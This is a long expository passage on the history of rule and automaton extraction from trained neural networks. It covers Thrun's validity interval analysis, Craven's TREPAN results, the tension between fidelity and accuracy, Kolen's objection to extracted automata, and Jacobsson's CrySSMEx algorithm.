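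Validity interval analysis, Thrun's method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, is more powerful because it also works backwards. To prove that certain conditions lead to "yes", the method starts from the assumption that the conditions hold and the answer is "no". It then narrows the range of every unit using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. It moves up and down through the layers until the ranges stop shrinking. If the ranges contradict one another, no input can satisfy the conditions and produce "no", so the rule is proved. In the example above, "no" would require both hidden units to be off. One is off only when the input is off and the other only when the input is on, so "no" is impossible.

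Thrun's method still analyses each layer of weights separately. Between layers, it keeps only a range of values for each unit and discards information about which combinations of those values can occur. It can therefore fail to prove a true rule and end up with a narrower one. It is also slow because every rule requires many rounds of linear programming, although Thrun reported reasonable running times even on larger networks.

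Thrun tested the method on a network with only five hidden units that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to distinguish safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into its table. One simple rule classified the arm as safe if the second joint was at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less, and it alone covered 17.1% of all possible positions. But the first 10 rules together covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. Each rule describes a box in the space of joint angles, and the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so ever smaller boxes are needed to fill the gaps near it.

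### Valid rules, too many to read

Thrun's 10,000 rules were all provably correct, but nobody could have understood the network by reading them. Thrun doubted that every network had a compact rule set and suggested that "neural networks are their own best description". If that is true of a particular network, extraction will fail on it no matter how fast the search is.

Extracted rule sets were long partly because of the language the rules were written in. For the puzzle about figures with six attributes, Alexander and Mozer's program needed only one m-of-n rule for each of the two hidden units. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, ended up with 104 conjunctive rules for the same puzzle, out of 59,049 possible ones. They blamed the large number mainly on how they had coded the attributes. They also warned that the simplest form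 of extraction, which records a network's output for every possible input, typically gives rules as hard to understand as the network.

Richer rules didn't solve the problem for larger networks. Craven observed that the output of decompositional methods tends to grow with the number of hidden units, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. He also found that almost none of the existing methods let users trade fidelity against length.

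*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) later applied m-of-n rules to much deeper networks and made that balance explicit. It measures a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest equivalent list of conjunctive rules, and gives complexity an adjustable weight against error. With a weight of zero, the program picks the most accurate rule, however long, while a large enough weight makes it pick a trivial one, such as a rule that is always true. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods were designed for shallower networks, with no more than three hidden layers.

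### What the hardness proofs establish

Theorists have also asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential search. According to Zhou, Golea showed at a 1996 workshop on rule extraction that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. No one knows an algorithm that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But Golea also showed that learning rules directly from data is NP-hard in many cases. The result is therefore no reason to abandon networks for algorithms that learn rules from data, which face the same difficulty and handle it by finding good rules instead of the best ones.

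*The truth is in there* (1997) named the factors that limit what extraction can achieve as one of the field's key challenges. Even so, researchers kept publishing new methods at about the same rate for about five years after Golea's result.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) located the difficulty more exactly by studying "sufficient reasons", parts of an input that determine the model's answer whatever the rest contains. A sufficient reason for "yes" is a valid conjunctive rule. For a single threshold unit, a computer can quickly check a sufficient reason, using the kind of sum described above, and can quickly find the shortest one. For a network with hidden layers, checking is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. Such a network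 can represent any logical formula, so checking a rule can be as hard as deciding whether a complicated formula is always true. Finding the shortest reason is harder still. These results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, reached similar conclusions for whole sets of rules. Checking them against a network is coNP-complete, and neither using the more compact m-of-n rules nor building the network entirely from on-off units removes the worst case. Wurm also proved that no finite set of such rules can fully determine a network built from ReLU units, which are common in modern networks and pass on positive totals but output zero otherwise, unless the network's output is constant. Any other ReLU network has a small region where the output varies but each rule's conditions hold either everywhere or nowhere.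 Rearranging the outputs within that region would give a different network that obeys all the same rules.

Thrun's program was verifying extracted rules in 1994, though Wurm later reported knowing of no previous attempt to do so.

These theorems don't show that the networks people actually trained were hard to explain. A worst-case result means that any fast method fails on some networks, and those networks may look nothing like one trained to recognise promoters or classify votes. The symmetry network of 1986, for example, has hidden units, but its explanation fits on a page. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and that interpretability also depends on people. Their results illustrate the gap between worst-case difficulty and readability, because finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people consider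 the most readable models available.

The proofs also concern rules that hold without exception. Someone who can accept a few errors can test a rule on a sample of inputs. If 1,000 random inputs that meet the rule's conditions all produce the predicted answer, one can be 95% confident that the rule fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs. The test takes 1,000 runs of the network, regardless of the number of hidden units. Craven's TREPAN used samples in this way to build a decision tree from a network's answers, so the tree was not guaranteed to match the network on every input. A sample can miss rare cases, such as the bridge where Pomerleau's Humvee swerved.

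## What query-based extraction achieved and why it was little used

TREPAN avoided the exponential search for rules by running the network on thousands of inputs and fitting a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in an answer) to the network's outputs. On most tasks the tree agreed with the network about nine times in ten, even when the model was a set of twenty networks with more than 10,000 weights in total. But the tree described only the outputs and did not explain the hidden units. Few people who only wanted readable rules used rule extraction, probably because they could train a decision tree directly on the data and usually lose only a few points of accuracy. Network size does not explain the low use, because very large networks came later.

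### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. Its program still had to check whether a network gave the same answer to every input in a region, which is hard when the network has hidden units. TREPAN, which followed in 1995, needs only the network's answer to one complete input at a time. Any classifier can provide that, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN would also work on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare each new case with stored examples.

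Craven's 1996 thesis gives the fullest account. It used samples ten times as large as those in the 1995 paper and allowed trees about twice as big, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Everything below comes from the thesis.

TREPAN begins by running the network on its training examples and replacing the correct answers with the network's own, mistakes included. The first tree is a single leaf, an end point that gives every case the same answer. TREPAN then turns one leaf at a time into a test with two branches. To choose the leaf, it calculates

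$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at leaf $N$, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. If 40% of cases reach a leaf and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, the score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that only 10% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

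An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data because each test divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by making up new inputs and running the network on them. On the thesis's classification tasks, it had at least 10,000 cases at a leaf before it chose a test or an answer there. Each made-up input has to satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf. Suppose the path requires $x_1$, a number between 0 and 1, to be above 0.4, and at least one of two conditions to hold: $x_1$ is below 0.6, or $x_2$ is true. If all values are equally likely, $x_1$ has a one-in-three chance of being below 0.6 once it is above 0.4, and $x_2$ has a one-in-two chance of being true. TREPAN picks one condition to enforce in proportion to these chances, so it picks the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it picks the second, it sets $x_2$ to true and draws any value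 above 0.4 for $x_1$, such as 0.65.

Real features are rarely so evenly spread, so TREPAN generates each value about as often as it occurs in the training data. This concentrates the tree's accuracy on the kinds of input the network will receive. But TREPAN draws each feature separately and mostly ignores the correlations between them, so if sex and pregnancy were separate features, it could generate an example that is both male and pregnant.

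The tests are m-of-n rules. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. From "2 of {$x_1$, $x_2$}" it can move to "2 of {$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}" or to "3 of {$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}". It keeps the two best candidates in each round and rejects any addition that doesn't change how the test divides the cases by a statistically significant amount. No feature may appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Without this restriction, even generating an input that satisfied all the tests could become an NP-hard problem, and TREPAN would face the same computational difficulty as the search methods.

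A leaf stays a leaf if the network almost certainly gives one answer to everything that reaches it. When every case so far has had the same answer, the number of cases needed to be confident is

$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions that the user will tolerate and $z$ depends on the confidence required. For 99% confidence that exceptions make up less than 5%, $z$ is 2.33 and about 103 cases are enough. There is also a limit on the size of the whole tree, which was 31 tests in these experiments. TREPAN compares the trees from each stage of growth on examples it has set aside, and returns the one with the highest fidelity.

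No step tries every possible rule, and the work needed to add a test grows only polynomially with the number of features and the sample size. A larger network increases the work only by taking longer to run.

### Six tasks

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks: recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, diagnosing heart disease, predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, recognising promoters, diagnosing faults on telephone lines, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. Each network had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units, except on the telephone task, where Craven used ensembles of twenty networks that combined their answers. The table compares the networks with TREPAN's trees and with C4.5, a popular program that learns decision trees directly from data. The percentages are averages on examples not used to train the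 networks or build the trees.

| Task | Weights and biases | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 267 | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Word stress | 2,342 | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 2,277 | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
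| Voting | 673 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, by 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Part of the advantage might have come from TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which C4.5 doesn't use, so Craven also ran an improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from data. TREPAN did better on five tasks and worse on word stress, so its trees had retained something the networks had learned.

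Craven chose these tasks because networks did better on them than trees did. The results show that an extracted tree can retain much of a network's advantage on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

Craven then removed parts of TREPAN to see which mattered. Without the made-up inputs, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, word stress and promoters, but on the telephone task fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven argued that the made-up telephone faults had lowered fidelity because they were unrealistic, since many features of a fault depend on one another. Expanding the best leaf first made little difference compared with growing the tree one level at a time, apart from giving finer control over the tree's size.

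Some of the trees were harder to read than their size suggests. The promoter trees averaged about 12 tests but 105 feature references, compared with 7 feature references in C4.5's trees. One tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests, but the first checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA "word". There are about 40 million ways to choose 14 conditions from 28. Craven measured readability by counting tests and features, assuming that simpler descriptions are easier to understand, and didn't try the trees out on readers.

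### What a fidelity of 90% leaves out

Fidelity, the rate at which an extracted model agrees with the network, is easy to overrate when the network is accurate. TREPAN's trees agreed with the promoter networks 89.1% of the time. The networks gave the correct answer 90.6% of the time, so a list of correct answers would have agreed with them more often than the trees did, without showing anything about how the networks worked.

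For tasks with only two possible answers, the figures in the table also show roughly what share of a network's mistakes its tree repeated. On promoters, the tree and network disagreed in 10.9% of cases, and exactly one of them was right each time. The network was right 3.2 points more often overall, so it must have been right and the tree wrong in about 7% of cases, and the reverse in about 4%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases altogether. The tree was also wrong in about 5.5%, so it repeated nearly 60% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives nearly 60% for protein-coding DNA, 85% for voting and 91% for heart disease. These results are much better than the 31% for Towell and Shavlik's rules on one of their DNA problems. Even so, the promoter tree gave the right answer in about two in five of the cases the network got wrong, so it could not explain those mistakes.

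Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained without extraction in mind, apparently the first time anyone had done so. One, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. It had 69 inputs, of which 20 were still connected after pruning, and 15 hidden units. The tree had to predict only whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall. Its fidelity reached nearly 80% with the first test and stayed at that level as TREPAN added more tests, up to the limit.

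Craven called this disappointing, but found that trading on the tree's predictions over the 216-day test period would have produced gains and losses very close to the network's. Most of the network's forecasts were near zero, so it switched constantly between predicting tiny rises and tiny falls, and the tree couldn't follow every switch. The tree did better on the large movements, which mattered most for profit. The tree predicted the direction correctly on 60.6% of days and the network on 61.6%, while C4.5 managed 52.8%, the same as assuming that each day would repeat the last. With so few days, none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

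The other network, by Crites and Barto, controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements came when the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were almost equal. These harmless disagreements lower fidelity as much as serious ones do, so fidelity can understate or overstate how good a description is.

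### The hidden units drop out

TREPAN is named after the trepan, a surgical instrument for boring a hole in the skull. Craven chose the name for its metaphorical meaning, but added that it also stands for "Trees parroting networks". The second meaning describes the method better, because TREPAN builds its tree from the network's answers without examining the network's internals. Two networks that give the same answers through entirely different hidden units will produce the same tree, apart from chance differences in sampling.

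The symmetry network of 1986 shows what query-based extraction loses. TREPAN could in principle produce a tree that classified all 64 rows correctly by comparing inputs at mirror positions. But the tree would not show what made the network interesting to read, which was that its weights are in the ratio 1:2:4 and that one hidden unit detects the cases its partner misses.

Craven had good reasons for not analyzing the hidden units, since describing each one separately can produce many rules that mean little. In the thesis's list of future work, Craven suggested inspecting a network's weights for useful combinations of inputs that TREPAN could then use in its tests. This would have used some of the network's internal structure, but only to suggest tests for the tree.

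A good summary of a network's answers might be enough for a bank or a hospital, but it was no use to a psychologist who wanted to know how the network represented grammar. The extraction method that scaled best had succeeded by setting aside how networks represent information internally, which was the original question of hidden-unit analysis. Progress in rule extraction therefore did little to sustain hidden-unit analysis.

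### Two goals that pulled apart

Even as a way of producing readable rules, extraction disappointed its developers. Craven ended the thesis by remarking that the subject was attracting growing attention. Three years later, in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that nearly a decade of active research had not had as much impact as it should have. They still believed that extraction mattered more than ever and could succeed if researchers addressed several commonly overlooked issues. They were partly making a case for their own approach, but their admission that the field had fallen short is credible because they had good reason to present it as a success.

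Zhou found a confusion in how researchers judged their results. The standard criteria, from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, included both fidelity and accuracy. If $f_R(x)$ is the rules' answer to an input $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's and $h(x)$ the correct one, then

$$\text{fidelity} = P\big(f_R(x) = f_N(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = P\big(f_R(x) = h(x)\big)$$

When a network gets a case wrong, rules extracted from it cannot both copy its answer and be correct, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy. Zhou had met this problem in practice with a program that produced rules of high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another. Several researchers had also reported rules that were more accurate than the network they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to that of the network.

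Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. Extracting rules *using* a network means treating it only as a tool for getting an accurate, readable classifier, so fidelity should be ignored. Someone who wants to understand a particular network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy instead. Rules that outperform the network are a bad sign here, because they can't be describing how it works.

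The conflict between fidelity and accuracy was often small. It arises only where the network is wrong, and in Craven's six tasks the trees were always less accurate than the networks, so copying the networks perfectly would have improved both measures. On the promoter task, the tree's accuracy would have risen from 87.4% to 90.6%. The conflict is therefore a weak technical explanation for low uptake. Confusing the two goals probably did more harm, because a method that scored fairly well on both could look successful in a paper without being the best choice for either kind of user.

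Zhou thought the main goal was an accurate, readable classifier and that understanding the network came second. So by 2004, a researcher in the field could treat the network as a means to an end. If the network was only a means, users needed a reason to use one at all.

### Training a readable model instead

The obvious alternative was to learn rules or a tree directly from the data. Andonie and Kovalerchuk (2004), in *Neural Networks for Data Mining*, called rule extraction from networks "a temporary solution" for getting results that people could interpret. They thought rules learned directly could be better, since rules taken from a network might carry over its limitations and quirks. They offered no experiments to support this, and Craven's results suggest the opposite, at least on tasks that suit networks.

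Many studies had found extracted models more accurate than readable models trained directly on the same data, but this wasn't always so. In *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, Löfström and Johansson (2005) observed that if it were, no one would have a reason to choose a less accurate technique just to get a readable model. They compared the two approaches on several public data sets and found that a few characteristics of the data were enough to predict which would do better. The form of the extracted model also made a large difference.

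Extraction meant training a network, running a second program on it and checking the result, for a gain that might not appear. Training a tree directly took one step and avoided the problem of fidelity, because the tree made the decisions itself and so described them exactly. Someone who kept a network in service and used an extracted tree to explain it had to accept that the tree would sometimes give a different answer from the network. This happened in 3% to 11% of cases on Craven's six classification tasks. Replacing the network with the extracted tree removed the mismatch but gave up some of the accuracy that had justified training a network.

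Extraction therefore made most sense where a network was clearly more accurate than a tree, an extracted tree kept most of the difference, and a few points of accuracy were worth the extra work. In Craven's experiments, heart disease was such a case, with a gain of 8.6 points over C4.5, but voting, with a gain of 1.6 points, probably wasn't. This is an inference from the size of the gains, since no one seems to have surveyed users about why they chose a method.

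### Missing tools and weak tests

Most users would also have had trouble finding a program to do it. Diederich, Tickle and Geva reported in *Quo Vadis?* (2010) that data mining tools generally didn't include rule extraction from networks, even after two decades of research and some significant applications. They expected that a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. Diederich and Tickle had co-written the 1995 survey that stressed the need for explanations.

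Neural networks were only a small part of that software. Andonie and Kovalerchuk cite a 1999 survey in which 10 of 43 data mining products involved neural networks. They add that many network modules were extremely basic and often gave users no insight into their data. A company that owned a product with a network module could train a network with it, but would have needed a separate program to extract rules.

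*Quo Vadis?* names two obstacles, the lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets. Even in Craven's experiments, which he described in 1996 as the most extensive so far, three of the six classification tasks had fewer than 500 examples, and the largest had 20,000. According to Andonie and Kovalerchuk, data mining aimed to handle 100,000 records or more. A business had little evidence that extraction would work on its own data, and even less that its staff would understand the rules.

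Weak evaluation can't fully explain why query-based extraction was little used. Software companies adopt many methods without rigorous comparisons, and poor testing may have been as much a result of low interest as a cause of it. Diederich and his colleagues were also reporting on their own field. Systematic comparisons, including *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021), came later, after demand for explanations of machine learning had revived for other reasons.

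### Did larger networks put an end to extraction?

Mueller and colleagues instead attribute the decline to larger networks, whose rules became too numerous to read. They add that the much larger networks after 2012 made the old methods intractable or too hard to interpret.

The dates of the growth in network size don't fit the original decline. Extraction papers disappeared from the main machine learning venues after 1995, and the number of new methods fell after 2002. AlexNet, the image classifier that began the era of large shared networks, appeared in 2012. It had about 60 million weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest systems in Craven's experiments, the telephone ensembles, which each combined twenty networks averaging about 540 weights. Growth could explain the fall after 2002 only if researchers were already using far larger networks by then, and Mueller and colleagues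 give no sizes for those years.

Even tiny networks could yield unreadable rules. Thrun's robot-arm network had five hidden units, and 10,000 rules still didn't cover all its behaviour. Across Craven's six classification tasks, fidelity was lowest for promoters, where the networks averaged 2,277 weights and biases, and higher for protein-coding DNA, where they had 2,641, so it did not always fall as networks grew. Craven attributed the low fidelity on promoters to the networks giving real weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which no small tree can do.

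The claim is stronger for methods that describe every unit, because their rule sets tend to grow with the network. It is also stronger for the years after 2012, although the kind of input may matter more in those years than the number of weights. The inputs in Craven's tasks were things people understand, such as a type of chest pain or a vote in Congress. An image classifier receives many thousands of pixel values, and a test such as "at least 14 of these 28 pixels are bright" doesn't explain the classifier's decision to a person, even if the tree copies the network accurately.

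Researchers also returned to extraction after 2015, when networks were growing fastest. *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests* (2021) extends extraction to combinations of many networks or many decision trees. In the same period, methods that don't require reading a model's hidden units became popular. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs around a single input.

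## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

The earlier rule-extraction methods mainly handled inputs presented all at once, such as a patient's symptoms. Recurrent networks, such as Elman's, read a sequence one symbol at a time, so researchers described them as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. By 1991 they had a working method for extracting these automata. Two years later a critic argued that the automata it produced could be illusions, but new methods kept appearing until the mid-2000s, though researchers seldom compared them. In 2018 the subject appeared again at a leading machine learning conference.

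### From hidden states to automaton states

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states can recognise this example. It starts in the state "even", switches state whenever it reads a 1, and accepts the string if it finishes in "odd". A language is *regular* if some finite automaton can recognise it.

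A recurrent network has much the same form. An automaton's next state depends on its current state and the symbol it reads. A network's next hidden state $s_{t+1}$ depends on its current one and the input $x_t$, with the weights $W$ fixed after training:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t; W)$$

Unlike an automaton, a recurrent network with $N$ hidden units has a continuous state of $N$ numbers, typically between 0 and 1. If the network has learned a regular language, its states might form a few clusters, one for each state of an automaton.

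Psychologists found such clusters around 1990, according to Jacobsson's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006). But some networks that had learned their task showed no clusters matching the expected automaton. Clusters also don't show how a network moves from one to another, as Elman pointed out at the time. Extraction addressed this by recording the moves.

### Cells, transitions and a smaller machine

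Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described what became the standard recipe at NIPS in 1991. (At the same conference, Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated another method.) The recipe has four steps:

1. Divide each hidden unit's range into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells.
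2. Start from the network's initial state, feed in each possible symbol, and note which cell the new state falls in.
3. Do the same from every newly reached cell until no new ones appear.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton by merging states that give the same answers whatever comes next.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to recognise strings with an odd number of 1s, and it answers "odd" when the first unit is above 0.5. With $q = 2$, each unit is either low or high, which makes four cells. The network starts at (0.1, 0.2), in the low–low cell. A 0 takes it to (0.2, 0.1), in the same cell, and a 1 takes it to (0.8, 0.3), in high–low. From there, a 0 leads to (0.9, 0.7), in high–high, and a 1 leads back to low–low. From (0.9, 0.7), a 0 leads to (0.8, 0.9), still in high–high, and a 1 leads to low–low. The search is now complete:

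| Cell | Answer | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low–low | even | low–low | high–low |
| high–low | odd | high–high | low–low |
| high–high | odd | high–high | low–low |

The last two rows have the same answer and lead to the same cells, so the program merges them, leaving the two-state automaton for odd and even. The network never reached the fourth cell.

Each cell is defined by all the hidden units together, so distributed representations aren't the obstacle they were for methods that described one unit at a time. The automaton shows what information the network retains as it processes input, but not what any single unit contributes.

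As a shortcut, the program explores only from the first point to reach each cell. When the network moved from (0.9, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.9), it stayed in the same cell, so the program treated the second point as if it would behave like the first.

The number of possible cells is $q^N$, since each of the $N$ units can be in any of $q$ intervals. Ten units with three intervals each give 59,049 cells, and 100 units with only two intervals each give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In practice a network visits a small fraction of these cells, but the number it visits can grow quickly as the cells get smaller.

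Giles and colleagues tested the method on a language whose automaton they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and labelled 1,000 strings with it, and the researchers trained networks with six or ten hidden units on those strings. They used various values of $q$ to extract automata from the three networks that had learned the training strings. One ten-state automaton appeared repeatedly, while the others were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers correctly guessed that the small, recurring automaton was the one that had labelled the strings.

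The networks made mistakes, usually on fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, but the extracted automaton made none. That is an excellent result for recovering the language, but it means the automaton didn't describe the networks exactly. In Zhou's terms, this was extraction *using* a network, not *for* one. Choosing the smallest automaton that appears most often favours simplicity over an accurate description of the network.

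### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (NIPS 1993) argued that such automata could be products of the extraction method. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The method groups hidden states by how close together they are, but nearby states can lead to very different outputs later.

Kolen showed this with a network of three hidden units that outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. A thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01, moved together at first. By the 17th step, some were producing A and others B, and by the 50th they had spread over the whole region the network's states could occupy.

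A simpler system from the same paper shows why smaller cells don't help. At each step, it doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range the result is in. It gives the same outputs for seven steps whether it starts from 0.300 or 0.301. At the eighth, the first number has become 0.8 and the second 0.056, so the outputs are C and A. Halving the gap, by starting from 0.3000 and 0.3005, delays the first difference in output by only one step.

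Points in the same cell will therefore eventually diverge, however small the cells are. An observer who sees only the cells will see the same state and symbol lead sometimes to one state and sometimes to another, so the system will look random even though it is completely deterministic. Kolen thought that distinguishing such a system from a random one with few states was probably intractable.

The second part of the objection concerns the class of machine. In one example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is to the right of a line and "l" if it is to the left. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Across wheels of every speed, the runs can be any length, so no finite automaton can check that they match to within one, because it would have to count without limit.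 Describing these records takes a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton.

If the observer divides the wheel into three regions instead of two, each turn produces three runs of nearly equal length. No context-free grammar can match the lengths of all three, so a more powerful context-sensitive grammar is needed. The wheels had not changed, so Kolen concluded that the complexity came from the observer's choice of regions.

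This second argument is weaker than the first when applied to a single trained network. The more powerful grammars are needed only because the observer pools wheels of every speed. A wheel with one fixed speed produces at most three kinds of turn with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list. Jacobsson also cites Peter Tiňo, who had developed several extraction methods, as pointing out that the wheel turns continuously and the observer divides its motion into steps, whereas a recurrent network already runs in steps. Jacobsson still thought the underlying problem was real, and the three-unit network supports this because it also runs in steps.

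Kolen allowed one exception. A network's real dynamics may not matter if someone trains it only to obtain an automaton and then discards it, as in the ten-state experiment. Kolen held that anyone who wanted to understand the network itself should study it as a dynamical system, by following how its continuous state changes over time.

### Replies to the objection

One response was to build networks from which automata were easier to extract. Zeng and colleagues used a step function instead of a smooth one to set each hidden unit's activity, so that states could only be at the corners of the space. Das and Mozer trained networks to form clusters. Kolen answered that states in Zeng's network "cluster" at the corners only in the way that they do in a digital circuit. A network was not needed just to learn regular languages, since Dana Angluin had published a tractable algorithm for that in 1987.

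Theoretical work provided a stronger reply. According to Jacobsson, Casey proved in 1996 that extraction can always work in principle if a network *robustly* carries out a finite automaton, which roughly means that small disturbances don't change the result. In the same year, Omlin and Giles presented a method for the reverse task of building a given automaton into a recurrent network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén later called it well established, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, that networks can reliably hold an automaton's states as regions of their hidden space.

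These results show that extracted automata need not be illusions, but they don't show whether a particular trained network is of the robust kind. Wiles and colleagues also showed that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise and generalise in ways that go beyond automata.

In 1997, Blair and Pollack turned the problem into a test by making the cells smaller and smaller and measuring the size of the extracted automaton. If the size levels off, the network is probably carrying out a finite automaton. If it keeps growing, the network is probably doing something else. The test gives evidence rather than proof, because no one can refine the cells forever. It uses the symptom that Kolen described to judge which networks the objection applies to.

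### Many methods, few comparisons

Most of the methods in Jacobsson's review date from after 1993, which suggests that the objection did not persuade researchers to give up. The review, which appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2005 and forms the first part of the thesis, points to a different weakness in the field, which hardly built on its own results.

Jacobsson counted eight techniques for dividing up the hidden states, including equal cells, several kinds of clustering and adjustable intervals. No study had compared them for extraction. Researchers collected the moves in two ways. *Searching* tries every symbol from every state, as in the recipe above. It always yields a complete automaton, but may fill it with states the network never enters in normal use. *Sampling* records the network while it processes real data. This leaves out those states, but the record can contain gaps and contradictions.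 Schellhammer and colleagues dealt with these in 1998 by discarding the rarer of two conflicting moves and sending unknown symbols to a "rescue state".

Only one paper by other researchers seemed to compare extraction techniques experimentally. Vahed and Omlin ignored the hidden units, ran a network on every string up to a set length, and fed its outputs to an existing algorithm that builds automata from examples. They reported that this method recovered the correct automaton more often than clustering did. But they tested it on only one ten-state automaton, and the number of strings grows very fast with string length and alphabet size. There are 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols with a two-symbol alphabet, and more than 10¹⁵ with a ten-symbol alphabet.

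Most of the other tests used small networks and simple languages with two symbols, though some used data such as exchange rates and measurements from a chaotic laser. No study had measured fidelity separately from accuracy, so nobody knew how well the automata reproduced the networks' mistakes. Researchers therefore had little reason to trust the automata to explain why a network failed.

The most widely used method was still the first one, from Giles and colleagues. Almost every later paper proposing a method cited their work, but these papers often didn't cite one another, and some similar techniques seem to have been developed independently. Jacobsson saw "very slow (if any) progress" towards more complex networks and tasks, and wrote that if extraction had really succeeded, it would have been among the first tools people used on a new kind of network. Open problems included dividing the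 states in a way suited to extraction, letting users trade readability against fidelity, and using automata to locate a network's errors.

### CrySSMEx

The second part of the thesis presents an algorithm, CrySSMEx, that solves some of these problems. It first records a network's hidden states and outputs on a sample of inputs. It starts with an automaton that has one state, covering the entire space of hidden states. It then looks for a state in which the same symbol has led to different outputs, and splits that state by drawing a boundary between the recorded points. If the outputs agree but the next states differ, it splits the state by next state instead. It merges states that behave alike and repeats the process until every recorded transition is deterministic. If it stops early, it still produces an automaton, with probabilities attached to the transitions.

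This addresses the first part of Kolen's objection, because a boundary appears only where the network's behaviour requires one. The distance between two points does not determine whether they share a state.

Jacobsson tried CrySSMEx on 100 networks, each with two hidden units, that had learned to predict strings of up to ten a's followed by the same number of b's. It extracted an 11-state automaton from every network. With equal cells, it typically took at least 1,600 cells to match a network's behaviour, and the automata had between 25 and 70 states. The language isn't regular if the strings can be of any length, so these automata could be correct only up to a limited length. With longer strings, some of the networks made complicated errors, and their automata seemed to grow without end.

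The largest test used an untrained network with 1,000 hidden units and more than a million weights, which were random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01. After six rounds, CrySSMEx had a 19-state automaton that correctly gave whether the output rose, fell or stayed the same at each of the 10,000 recorded steps. A few states were enough to describe the network because its weights were so small that earlier inputs soon had little effect on it. With larger random weights, the automaton sometimes grew indefinitely. The test shows that a large number of hidden units doesn't by itself prevent extraction, but not that anyone could extract a readable automaton from a large network trained on a hard task.

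Jacobsson also applied CrySSMEx to the equation $x \to ax(1-x)$, which Kolen had used as an example. For some values of $a$, an automaton with two or three states predicted the system forever. In the chaotic cases, as the objection implies, a finite automaton could approximate the system only for a while. Its size grew exponentially from round to round, and each extra step of correct prediction required more new states than the last.

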